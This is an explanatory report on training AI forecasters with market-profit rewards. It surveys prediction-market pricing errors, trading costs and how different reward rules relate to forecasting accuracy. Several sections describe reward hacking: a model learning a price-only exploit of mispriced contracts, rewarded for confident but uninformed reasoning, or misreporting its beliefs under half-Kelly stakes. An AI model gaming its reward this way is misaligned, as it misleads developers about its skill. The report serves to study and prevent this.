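# When AI Forecasters Trained for Profit Learn to Exploit Market Mispricing

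## Prices, profits and forecasting skill

An AI forecaster is a language model that assigns probabilities to future events, such as a central bank cutting interest rates in March. Developers usually train one by scoring its probabilities once the outcomes are known. They can also use a profit reward, which is based on the money the model's bets would have made at the prices on a prediction market, an exchange where people bet on such events.

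Suppose a thousand contracts each cost 5 cents and pay 1 dollar if some event happens, and the events happen 3% of the time rather than the 5% the price implies. A model that bets against every contract, at 95 cents a bet, spends 950 dollars and collects 970, for a profit of 20 dollars. This is a price-only rule because it uses no information about the events except the price, so the model would place the same bets if the text of every question were scrambled. The profit comes from a narrow exploit, meaning a recurring pricing error, whereas a trader with an information edge profits from knowing something about the event that the price does not reflect.

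The 3-in-100 figure is an illustration from *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), a study of over 300,000 contract prices on the US exchange Kalshi. The study did find that cheap contracts paid out too rarely for their price, an old pattern in betting known as the favourite-longshot bias. Other exchanges may not show the same bias. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) found that bets on unlikely outcomes on Polymarket, another large exchange, lost 6.3 cents per dollar when every contract counted equally but gained 4.1 cents per dollar when they first grouped related contracts by event.

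### What a contract costs and what its price means

On 7 May 2025, six days before the US government published its inflation figure for April, Kalshi listed a contract on whether monthly inflation would come in above 0.3%. A Yes contract cost 32 cents and a No contract cost 72 cents, and whichever proved correct would pay a dollar. Buying both therefore cost $1.04 for a certain payout of $1.

The extra 4 cents are the spread. Every trade on Kalshi matches a Yes buyer with a No buyer, and together they put up the dollar that the winner collects. The best standing bid for Yes was 28 cents, so anyone who wanted No at once had to put up the other 72. Someone who wanted Yes could pay 32 cents immediately, or post a bid of 30 cents and wait. The trader who posts an offer is the maker, and the trader who accepts it is the taker. Makers get better prices but risk finding no taker.

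Exchanges also charge fees. In the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, which ended in April 2025, Kalshi charged takers 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars, and rounded the total up to the next cent. Before rounding, the fee was 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents and about a third of a cent at 5 or 95 cents. Makers paid nothing. InGame (2026), a trade publication, reported that by September 2026 the taker formula was the same and makers paid a quarter of it, though only some markets charge makers, according to Kalshi's *Fees* page. Robinhood, a brokerage that passes trades to Kalshi, charges a flat 2 cents.

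These sums matter because the model in the opening case earns only 2 cents per contract. Kalshi's taker fee would reduce that to 1.67 cents, and Robinhood's would reduce it to zero. The spread can reduce profit more than fees do. If 5 cents is the midpoint between a bid of 4 and an offer of 6, then No costs 96 cents, which halves the profit before any fee. InGame puts spreads at 1 to 2 cents in busy markets and at 5 to 10 cents or more in thin ones. So a rule that looks profitable at the last traded price can lose money at the prices a trader could actually get.

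Return on investment divides the gain by everything the trader paid:

R = (Y − P − C) / (P + C)

Y is 1 if the contract pays and 0 if it doesn't, P is the price and C is the fee. With Kalshi's taker fee, each No contract in the opening case returns about 4.9% if it wins and loses the whole stake otherwise, for an average return of about 1.7%. Buyers of Yes at 5 cents lose 40% of their money on average, even before fees, because the same 2-cent pricing error is a much larger share of a 5-cent stake than of a 95-cent one.

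A price of 5 cents for a Yes contract that pays $1 if the event happens is often read as a 5% chance, because trading ties the price to traders' beliefs. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% expects the contract to pay 10 cents on average, so the trader buys at 5 cents and pushes the price up. Traders who think the chance is 2% push it down. The price ends up somewhere within the range of traders' beliefs, but exactly where is less obvious. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) questioned reading prices as probabilities, using a model in which traders care only about expected gain and put all their money on the side they prefer. In that model, a price of p is compatible with an average belief anywhere from p² to 2p − p², which at 5 cents is a range from 0.25% to nearly 10%.

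Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* with conditions under which the price equals the average belief, and showed that the two are usually close under a broad class of models. They are equal if, for example, traders size their bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth and their beliefs are spread symmetrically. For most purposes, the price can therefore still be read as the average belief, though that belief may be wrong. A mispricing is a gap between the price and how often such contracts pay out, and it is systematic if it recurs across a recognisable class of contracts.

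### Scoring the forecasts themselves

Forecasts can also be scored directly against outcomes, without a market. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the log score falls without limit as the forecaster approaches certainty in the wrong answer.

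Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a 60% chance, for which Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. If they only had to name the more likely outcome, they would give the same answer and be right equally often, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

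A good score takes two different abilities. Calibration means that the probabilities match the frequencies: of the events a forecaster puts at 20%, about 20% happen. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits accordingly:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

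When events are grouped by forecast, the first term is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and how often its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals b(1 − b), where b is the share of them that happen.

The table uses the same thousand 5-cent contracts, 30 of which pay out. The informed forecaster in the last row has done some research. It gives 100 of the contracts a 21% chance of paying out, and 21 of them do. It gives the other 900 a 1% chance, and 9 of them pay out. Profits are based on one bet per contract, at 5 cents for Yes or 95 cents for No, with no trading costs.

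| Forecaster | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | Log score | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 5% on all | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0295 | −0.140 | none |
| Price-only rule | 3% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.0291 | −0.135 | $20 |
| Informed forecaster | 21% on 100, 1% on 900 | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0255 | −0.102 | $52 |

The price-only rule is perfectly calibrated here but has no resolution, so good calibration is no evidence that a model can tell one event from another. The raw Brier scores aren't much help either. They all look very good next to 0.25 because rare events are easy to score well on. The score gap is more useful, as it measures how much better the forecaster does than the market price on the same questions. Yang and colleagues recommend a market baseline for a similar reason, since a raw score mixes the forecaster's skill with how predictable the events were.

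The informed forecaster beats the price's score by 0.0040, ten times the rule's margin of 0.0004, but it earns only 2.6 times as much as the rule.

### Learning from outcomes

In reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to the same question, a reward function scores each one, and the training algorithm makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had their model write eight chains of reasoning per question, each ending in a probability. They used a proper score of that final probability as the reward and did not score the reasoning.

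The method had its big successes in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer immediately. Forecasts can be checked in a similar way once the outcome is known. As *Future-as-Label* (2026) points out, the outcomes are objective and independent of the model, so nobody has to grade the answers by hand. The news also supplies new questions every day.

The supervision is slow, however, because the reward is known only once the event resolves. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live training environment that stores each forecast and fills in the reward at that point. It is quicker to train on questions that have already resolved and show the model only evidence from before a cut-off date, but any later information that slips through gives the answer away. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained on 10,000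 Polymarket questions in chronological order and used each one only once, because on a second pass the model learned what had happened.

Noise is the harder problem. Each question yields a single yes or no, which is very little evidence about whether 5% was a better forecast than 2%. Suppose the true chance is 5% and the model samples both answers. Nineteen times in twenty the event doesn't happen, and the 2% answer gets the better Brier score by 0.0021. When the event does happen, the 5% answer scores better by 0.0579. Averaged over many questions, the 5% answer is better by 0.0009, but it takes roughly 200 such questions for that average advantage to be as large as its standard error.

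Details of the algorithm can distort this fragile average. The standard version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method, divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. With only two answers in the group, this turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, whatever the margin. The overconfident 2% answer then receives +1 nineteen times out of twenty and −1 once, so training favours it. Both Turtel teams dropped the division in their main experiments for related reasons.

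Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much noise in the training data can harm a model. Levy took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and replaced it with 0 or 100 using a coin flip weighted by that chance. A small model trained on the flips solved about 65% of the original problems, compared with 75% for the same model trained on the true answers. Rewarding the model only for correct formatting gave about 67.5%, so training on the noisy answers was slightly worse than training on no answers at all. In an earlier experiment, Levy trained models on real questions with their final outcomes, and those models ended up answering 50% to every question.

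That result probably makes outcome training look worse than it is. In an October 2026 note, Levy regrets keeping the division by the standard deviation in those runs and says it weakens the outcome-based results. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues removed the division, trained on about 7,000 questions, and got better Brier scores than the untrained model under all five scoring rules they tried. Models can therefore learn from single outcomes, but this takes many questions and some care.

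Even when training works, the reward depends only on the final forecast and the outcome, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-researched forecast of the same number. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) warns that, for this reason, rewards based on outcomes alone may reinforce shortcuts. A proper score at least limits the reward for a shortcut. Under such a score, the 3% rule in the table scores almost the same as the market price, with only a tiny gain.

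The same training loop can reward profit by replacing the Brier score with the gain or loss on a bet. Yang and colleagues describe the Brier score as absolute, because it compares a forecast with what happened, and market return as relative, because it also depends on the price. A forecaster with a worse Brier score can therefore earn a higher return. Finance researchers have encountered the same distinction. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that the M6 forecasting competition had already highlighted the difference between predicting well and making profitable decisions.

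A model that buys No on every 5-cent contract wins 97 bets out of 100, and training will strengthen whatever reasoning it wrote before betting, including a confident analysis of an event it knows nothing about. Its rising profit looks like growing skill, so profit alone doesn't show whether the model has learned to forecast events or to exploit mispricing.

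## Documented pricing errors in betting markets

In the favourite-longshot bias, the oldest and best-documented pricing error in betting, bets on unlikely outcomes (longshots) return less per dollar than bets on likely ones (favourites). Richard Griffith described the pattern among American horse-race bettors in 1949, and Richard Thaler and William Ziemba surveyed the evidence in 1988. *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) measured it on 5.6 million horse starts in US races between 1992 and 2001. Betting at random lost 23% of the money staked, betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%, and betting on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61%.

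All of these bettors lost money because racetracks run pari-mutuel betting, in which the track pools the stakes, takes a cut and divides the rest among the winners. *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets* (Whelan, 2026) notes that no group of bets made a profit in the early findings either. A racetrack bettor who knew about the bias could therefore reduce their losses but not make a profit. On an exchange, a longshot buyer's losses go to the trader on the other side, minus fees, so a rule that uses only prices can make money if its costs are low enough.

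The bias also has exceptions. Snowberg and Wolfers cite two studies that found no sign of it in more than 5,000 races in Hong Kong and 1,738 in Japan. Later researchers didn't find it on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. On InTrade, a commercial one, longshots were overpriced well before a market closed but not shortly before it closed. The wait for payment could explain this, since a trader who bets against a 5-cent contract may have to tie up 95 cents for months to earn 5 cents.

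### Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues collected the last price before closing for 46,282 Kalshi contracts. Where they could, they also collected prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days before closing. Counting both sides of each trade gave them 313,972 prices. They left out hourly markets, contracts with less than $1,000 of trading, and contracts whose final spread exceeded 20 cents.

Buyers who paid 10 cents or less for a contract lost over 60% of their money on average. Contracts priced above 50 cents earned small positive returns, and for those above 70 cents the gains were statistically significant even after fees.

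The average return across all contracts was about −20% before fees. This average counts every contract equally, whatever its price, so it can be negative even though traders' gains and losses in money cancel out. In the opening case, the Yes buyer loses 40% and the No buyer gains 2.1%, for an average of −19%, although the same 2 cents moves from one to the other.

The error is small in cents. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the profit on Yes contracts at each price. The line implies an average loss of about 1.6 cents on a contract that costs 5 cents, an average gain of about 1.5 cents on one that costs 95 cents, and a break-even price near 51 cents. They found the pattern in both heavily and lightly traded contracts.

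Takers lost 31.5% on average, while makers, on the other side of the trade, lost 9.6%. Part of the gap arises because takers bought more of the cheap contracts, but both groups lost money on those. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more made most of the profit, earning an average return of 2.6%.

### Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used far more data, covering 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated the return on each purchase before fees, assuming the buyer held the contract until the outcome was known. They counted purchases below 10 cents as longshots and those at 90 cents or more as favourites, then averaged the returns in three ways.

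| What counts equally | Longshot return | 95% interval | Favourite return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% | 0.24% to 0.31% |
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% | 0.60% to 1.07% |
| Every event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% | 0.35% to 0.44% |

Bets on favourites gained under every method, but the result for longshots was positive under some methods and negative under others. The most striking loss, 19.3 cents per dollar, is the least certain because its interval includes zero.

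The sign changes because Polymarket groups related contracts under one event. "Presidential Election Winner 2024", for instance, had a separate contract for each candidate. Events with many contracts tended to have worse longshot returns, and they dominate an average that weights every contract equally. Giving each event the same weight instead raises the average return by 10.3 percentage points. Weighting events by the money longshot buyers spent on them then lowers the average return by 23.4 points, because the events that drew the most money had worse returns.

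Two developers who build training sets from the same exchange could reward opposite rules about cheap contracts, depending on how they sample contracts. On these figures, if a developer picks contracts at random, a model that buys every longshot loses 6.3% on average. If the developer picks an event at random and then one of its contracts, the same rule earns 4.0%.

The 19% loss on longshots comes from a small pricing error. The average longshot purchase cost 1.17 cents, and these contracts paid out 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied. A trader who took the other side at nearly 99 cents would have earned about 0.2%. The errors are larger in the middle of the price range. With each contract weighted equally, contracts bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 points more often.

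The bias also varies by subject. In the table below, an asterisk marks returns whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Category | Longshots, per contract | Longshots, per dollar | Favourites, per contract | Favourites, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | −14.8%* | −12.6%* | +0.64%* | +0.54%* |
| Politics | −16.3%* | −46.2%* | +1.04%* | +1.42%* |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% | −0.23%* | +0.14% |
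| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4%* | +0.09% | +1.83%* |
| Weather | −25.2%* | +24.7%* | +0.50%* | +0.03% |
| Culture | −26.5%* | −18.8% | +0.74%* | +0.83%* |
| Technology | −20.7%* | −18.9% | +0.82%* | +0.85%* |

Only crypto and politics show the full pattern under both methods. Sports, the category with the most contracts, doesn't show it at all, although the dollar-weighted longshot return there is too uncertain (from −75% to +111%) to be much evidence either way.

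### How the error changes with subject and time

A fixed rule about cheap contracts also ignores the time left before the outcome. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined both subject and timing using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le fitted this equation to trades at prices between 5 and 95 cents:

logit(q) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the price, q is how often such contracts pay out, and logit(x) is the logarithm of x / (1 − x). Prices match frequencies if a is 0 and b is 1. They are too close to 50% if b is above 1, which is the favourite-longshot pattern, and too extreme if b is below 1.

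On Kalshi, the slope b for political contracts was above 1 at almost every distance from the outcome and reached 1.83 between two days and a month before. That slope alone implies that a political contract priced at 70 cents has about an 83% chance of paying out. Sports prices were close to accurate in the last two days but had a slope of 1.74 more than a month ahead. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days, with slopes between 0.69 and 0.97. Contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather, so a rule of buying at that price would make money in politics but lose money in weather.

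Polymarket's political prices showed the same compression, with an average slope of 1.45. Bürgi and colleagues, however, found a weaker link between price and profit in politics than in most other Kalshi categories. They weighted each contract's daily prices equally and looked only at the last ten days, whereas Le covered longer horizons and gave more weight to heavily traded contracts. A few heavily traded elections could account for much of the difference between the two results. Le also estimates that roughly half of the variation in slopes across subjects, times and trade sizes is noise, after accounting for related contracts.

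A separate study of Polymarket gives the weather result some support. In *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) followed contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Each city and day usually had 7 to 11 contracts covering different temperature ranges, and exactly one paid out. The researchers compared outcomes with prices from 48 hours to 1 hour before the day's temperature peak.

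Two days before the peak, longshots (contracts at 10 cents or less) cost about 0.9 cents too much on average. That error faded, and 3 to 9 hours before the peak they were slightly too cheap. By six hours before the peak, favourites priced between 75 and 95 cents cost about 10 cents too much. This is the reverse of the usual bias, and the error is more than ten times as large as the earlier one on longshots. Qiu and Qiu suggest that traders become overconfident about the leading temperature range once they have ruled out most of the others, but they did not test this.

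Even so, the prices as a whole became more accurate as the peak approached. A smooth correction fitted to earlier prices improved the log score on the July data by only 0.0006, too small a gain to distinguish from zero. The overpriced favourites made up a small share of all contracts, so correcting them hardly changed the average score.

### Related contracts that do not add up

Some errors are visible from the prices alone and allow arbitrage, a profit that doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose exactly one of three candidates must win. If Yes contracts on them cost 40, 35 and 20 cents, a trader can buy all three for 95 cents and be certain to collect $1. If the three cost $1.05 in total, the trader can buy No on every candidate for $1.95 and collect $2, because two of the three must lose.

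Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched for such gaps in Polymarket contracts that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. Of 1,578 markets with several possible outcomes, 662 had at least one. The researchers estimate that traders extracted about 40 million dollars from these gaps and from similar ones between the Yes and No sides of a single contract. The most successful account made about 2 million dollars in just over 4,000 transactions.

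These profits were not certain, because a trader has to place each order separately and the price of the last contract may move after the trader has bought the others. Saguillo and colleagues grouped purchases that an account made within about an hour, so their total probably includes some trades that carried real risk between purchases. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time. A trained model can carry out arbitrage without predicting who will win, but it must understand which contracts exclude one another.

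### Why longshots cost too much

How widely the bias appears should depend on its cause. If the bias arises because people misjudge small chances, it should appear wherever they bet. If a fee or a betting format produces it, an exchange with different rules might not have it.

Researchers have long disputed why bettors accept bad prices on unlikely winners. Bettors may misjudge the probability, believing that a 1% chance is closer to 2%, or they may know the true chance but enjoy the prospect of a large win. Odds on the winner of a race can fit both explanations. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore tested whether each explanation could also account for the prices of compound bets, such as the exacta, in which the bettor names the first two horses in order, and the trifecta, which requires the first three. Their evidence favoured misjudged probabilities.

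Bürgi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a model of Kalshi. In the model, traders disagree about the chance of an event, and their average belief lies somewhat closer to 50% than the truth:

average belief = π + β × (0.5 − π)

Here π is the true chance and β is the strength of the misjudgement. The researchers chose a β of 0.09, which turns a true chance of 3% into an average belief of about 7%. Values from 0.06 to 0.12 fitted the returns best. When they set β to zero, so that traders disagreed but were right on average, the model predicted that makers would profit most on the cheapest contracts, but in the data makers lost money on those.

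However, the model assumes that every trader maximises expected profit, so it does not test whether the losses come from a taste for risk or from misjudgement. In an earlier version of the study, Bürgi and colleagues acknowledged that a liking for high-variance bets could also explain the losses, but they couldn't check because Kalshi's data do not identify the traders.

Polymarket's data identify accounts, so Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could look for habitual longshot buyers. Each month they ranked accounts by how strongly they had favoured longshots over the previous six months, after adjusting for their other trading habits. The top tenth made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value, so some accounts do keep favouring longshots. But these accounts lost 22.0% on those purchases, close to the 20.3% that the others lost. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea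 that a distinct group of risk-lovers inflates longshot prices. The test seems weak, because anyone who buys at an inflated price can expect about the same loss, whoever inflated it.

Their evidence against misjudgement is more persuasive. People who overrate small chances should cause the clearest errors at the lowest prices, but on Polymarket the errors below 10 cents were tiny and changed direction from one price to the next. A general human tendency should also show up in sports markets, but they found no such pattern there. Misjudgement does fit the errors in the middle of the price range, where contracts below 50 cents paid out less often than their prices implied and those above 50 cents paid out more often.

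Differing beliefs can produce the bias at a racetrack even if bettors are right on average. Suppose the favourite in a two-horse race has a 70% chance of winning and the track takes no cut. At fair odds, half the bettors would prefer the favourite and half the longshot, so they would stake equal sums. But equal sums in a pari-mutuel pool produce equal odds. The odds can stabilise only if the favourite pays better than fair odds, which attracts more than half of the money. Bürgi and colleagues give this example and note that it does not apply to Kalshi, where traders deal with each other at agreed prices. Disagreement may still matter on exchanges if prices reflect whichever traders are keenest to buy. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe consider this consistent with their results but could not test it.

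Market design seems to affect how much longshot buyers lose more than it explains why they lose. With every contract weighted equally, longshot buyers on Polymarket lost 31.2% when they accepted a seller's offer and only 3.5% when they posted their own. They still lost 5.2% in markets without a reported fee. Longshots might also be overpriced because betting against them ties up too much cash. Polymarket reduces the cash traders need by letting them share collateral across some sets of mutually exclusive contracts, but longshot losses were slightly larger there (7.8%) than elsewhere (5.9%). These comparisons involve different events, so they can't show what would happen if Polymarket changed its rules.

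Misjudged probabilities probably best explain the pricing errors on Kalshi, with spreads and fees adding to the takers' losses. No single explanation accounts for the differences between subjects on Polymarket.

### What remains after fees and spreads

Trading costs use up most of the gain from betting against cheap contracts. The Kalshi study implies an error of 1.6 cents at a price of 5 cents. With a 2-cent spread, a taker who buys No pays 1 cent to the spread and about a third of a cent in fees, which leaves roughly a quarter of a cent on a 95-cent stake. The same trade loses money if the spread is 5 cents.

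Makers avoid the spread, and their 2.6% return on contracts at 50 cents or more is the best evidence that traders can profit on Kalshi after costs. The maker fee that Kalshi has since introduced in some markets would take about 0.9% of the stake at 50 cents and less than 0.1% at 95 cents, so much of the profit would remain. But makers may find no taker, and the sums available can be tiny. In the inflation market described earlier, traders could buy only $33.60 worth of Yes and $16.80 worth of No at the best prices. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that small volumes, risk and ignorance of the bias may all have kept professional investors from trading enough to eliminate it.

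On Polymarket, buyers who accepted a seller's offer earned 0.88% per dollar on favourites, but lost 0.46% when every contract was weighted equally. Both figures account for the spread but not for fees. At the rate that Qiu and Qiu apply to weather markets, the fee on a 95-cent contract is about 0.24 cents. Dollar-weighted gains were largest in finance (1.8%) and politics (1.4%), which leaves more room for costs in those categories.

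Qiu and Qiu also tested two price-only rules on their July data, with price ranges and time windows set using earlier months. One rule bought No on favourites in the last 12 hours before the temperature peak. It won 20.7% of its bets, but the winning contracts were cheap enough for the rule to return 50.7% after fees. That return is based on 184 bets, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 103%, and doesn't account for spreads or the limited number of contracts on offer at each price.

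The other rule was to buy No on contracts priced at 10 cents or less, 30 to 48 hours before the peak. It won 97.8% of its 11,924 bets but still lost 0.13% before fees and 0.23% after them. Losses this small could be due to chance.

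## What a profit reward pays for

To reward a forecast with profit, a developer needs a rule that turns the forecast into a bet. Some rules pay the same for a perfect forecast and an absurd one, while others make profit depend heavily on accuracy. In the formulas below, p is the model's forecast, q is the price of a Yes contract in dollars, π is the true chance of the event, and y is its outcome (1 or 0). The formulas omit trading costs until those costs affect the result.

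### One share per question

The simplest rule buys one Yes share if the forecast is above the price and one No share otherwise. The expected profit is then:

π − q, if p is above q

q − π, if p is below q

The forecast affects only the choice between the two lines. A model can't gain by misreporting what it believes, so the reward is proper. But every other forecast on the same side of the price earns as much as the honest one, so the reward is not strictly proper.

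Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and the true chance is 38%. A No share costs 60 cents and pays out 62% of the time, for an average profit of 2 cents. A model that forecasts 38% earns that profit by buying No, and so does a model that forecasts 0%. No forecast could earn more from this contract, but the 0% forecast has a squared error of 0.1444 against the true chance, compared with 0.0004 for the market price.

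If a training algorithm samples forecasts of 38%, 20% and 0% for this question, all three get the same reward, so the model can't learn which is best. It can only learn that all three beat a forecast above 40%, and it learns even that slowly. A No share gains 40 cents or loses 60, so it takes about 590 such questions for the average profit of 2 cents to be as large as its standard error.

The one-share reward would measure accuracy properly if prices were random. Suppose a computer drew each price evenly from 0 to 1 dollar, without regard to the event. For a given outcome, the average profit over all possible prices would be:

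∫₀ᵖ (y − q) dq + ∫ₚ¹ (q − y) dq = ½ − (p − y)²

The first integral covers prices below the forecast, where the model buys Yes, and the second covers the rest. The result is half a dollar minus the Brier score, so this reward would rank forecasts exactly as the Brier score does. With a true chance of 38%, a forecast of 38% would earn 26.4 cents on average and a forecast of 0% would earn 12 cents. The 0% forecast would earn less because the model would buy No at prices below 38 cents, where Yes is the better purchase. The difference of 14.4 cents is the square of the gap between the 0% forecast and the true chance.

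Traders push real prices towards the true chance, so the prices are not spread like this. If prices for this event always fell between 33 and 43 cents, forecasts of 33% and 0% would lead to the same bets and the same rewards. An error costs the model money only if the price lies between the forecast and the true chance. Where longshots are priced above their true chance, forecasting 0% for each of them earns as much as perfect forecasts would.

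### One dollar per question

Under a per-dollar reward, the forecaster stakes a dollar on each question instead of buying one share. The expected return is π/q − 1 on Yes and (1 − π)/(1 − q) − 1 on No. Again, the forecast matters only through which side of the price it falls on, but cheap contracts now count for much more. If a 5-cent contract is 2 cents too cheap, a dollar spent on Yes returns 40% on average. In the opening case, where the contract was 2 cents too expensive, No returned 2.1%.

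A winning contract bought at 1 cent earns a profit of 99 dollars per dollar staked, which can outweigh dozens of losses. A per-dollar reward therefore favours models that find underpriced longshots, and it is very noisy.

In *Learning predictive models for match outcomes in US sports*, Zimmermann simulated $100 bets on each of the 67 games in a college basketball tournament. The most accurate of three models picked 70% of the winners and lost $231. Another picked 69% and gained $294, because it got five upsets right and the first got none. A gain of about 4% on 67 bets could easily be luck. When Zimmermann repeated the simulation on a full professional basketball season, none of the models made money.

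### Log wealth and the Kelly criterion

Flat bets ignore how far the forecast is from the price because the stake never changes. A log-wealth reward can fix this. The model bets from a bankroll, and the reward is the change in the bankroll's logarithm. In 1956 John Kelly showed that a bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth also maximises its long-run growth rate. His rule for doing so, the Kelly criterion, stakes the following share of the bankroll:

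(p − q) / (1 − q) on Yes, if p is above q

(q − p) / q on No, if p is below q

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-wealth reward for AI agents that bet through a simulated season of English football. After each day of matches, the agent receives the logarithm of the ratio of its new bankroll to its old one. Over the season, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the starting one. The agents choose their own stakes, so they have to learn to size their bets sensibly as well as forecast well.

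When the stake follows the Kelly criterion, the link between reward and accuracy is exact. If the event happens, the bankroll becomes p/q times as large. If it doesn't, the bankroll becomes (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as large. Taking logarithms turns each ratio into a difference between the forecast's log score and the price's log score. The reward is thus the score gap under the log score, and its expected value is:

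expected growth = D(π, q) − D(π, p)

D(π, x) = π log(π/x) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − x))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when x equals the true chance and grows as x moves away from it. The bankroll grows on average only if the forecast diverges less from the true chance than the market price does. The model can't change the market's divergence, so it can raise its reward only by reducing its forecast's divergence, which makes the reward strictly proper.

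The table applies all three rewards to the 40-cent contract with a true chance of 38%.

| Forecast | Squared error against the true chance | One-share profit | Per-dollar return | Expected log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0 | 2 cents | 3.3% | +0.0008 |
| 36% | 0.0004 | 2 cents | 3.3% | about 0 |
| 20% | 0.0324 | 2 cents | 3.3% | −0.085 |
| 0% | 0.1444 | 2 cents | 3.3% | minus infinity |

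The model that forecasts 36% roughly breaks even, because its forecast is as far from the true probability as the price is. The model that forecasts 20% bets on the right side but stakes half its bankroll on a small advantage, so its wealth shrinks by about 8% per bet. The model that forecasts 0% stakes everything and has a 38% chance of losing it all on the first bet.

The log-wealth reward also gives more credit for knowledge of events than the one-share reward does. On the thousand 5-cent contracts from the start of the report, the informed forecaster's reward is 7.7 times the price-only rule's under the log-wealth reward, compared with 2.6 times under the one-share reward.

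But correcting a pricing error still pays. The price-only rule forecasts 3% on every contract, so it stakes 40% of its bankroll on No each time. If the contracts settled one after another and trading were free, the rule would multiply its bankroll by 132 over the thousand bets. The rule must get the size of the error roughly right, because one that forecast 1% would stake 80% each time and lose money in the long run. A log-wealth reward can therefore teach a model to forecast how often contracts at each price pay out, which is a more refined price-only rule than always buying No.

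The reward can also stop being proper if the developer changes the stake. Bettors often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, since their estimates may be wrong. Grady and colleagues mention Bill Benter, who did so when he bet on Hong Kong horse races using a computer model. A developer might halve the stakes for the same reason, or to reduce noise in training. Half the Kelly stake at a forecast of p gives the same result as the full stake at the average of p and q, so a model rewarded this way does best by reporting twice its actual disagreement with the market. In the example, it does best to report 36% when it believes 38%.

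### Profit without a better forecast

Kelly stakes correspond to the log score, and other scoring rules have their own matching bets. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show how to derive a bet size from any strictly proper scoring rule. They then prove that the expected profit from these bets splits into three parts:

expected profit = score gap + divergence from the market − liquidity loss

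The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price, and it is never negative. The liquidity loss is the extra cost of a large order, which uses up the best offers and fills the rest at worse prices.

For the Brier score, the matching bet is 2(p − q) Yes shares, or that number of No shares if the result is negative. Without liquidity loss, the split can be checked by multiplying out both sides:

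2(p − q)(y − q) = [(q − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − q)²

The left side is the profit. On the right, the square brackets contain the score gap, and the last term is the divergence. In the 40-cent example, the model that forecasts 0% buys 0.8 of a No share. It earns 1.6 cents on average despite its poor forecast, because its divergence of +0.160 outweighs its score gap of −0.144.

The theorem guarantees a profit to anyone who outscores the market, provided the divergence covers the liquidity loss. Gu and colleagues also prove that essentially no other way of sizing bets offers this guarantee. In their three-outcome example, a forecaster beats the price on the Brier score but loses money with Kelly stakes. The forecast gives 4% to an outcome whose true chance is 80%, while the price gives it 10%. Kelly stakes follow the log score, on which the forecast is worse than the price, so the growth formula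 predicts the loss.

The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse, because divergence alone can produce a profit. That couldn't happen on an older type of prediction market, in which a program sets prices by formula and changes them with every trade. There, a trader who buys until the price matches their forecast has a liquidity loss exactly equal to the divergence, so their profit equals the score gap. Kalshi and Polymarket instead match buyers with sellers. A small order fills at the posted price, so no liquidity loss offsets the divergence.

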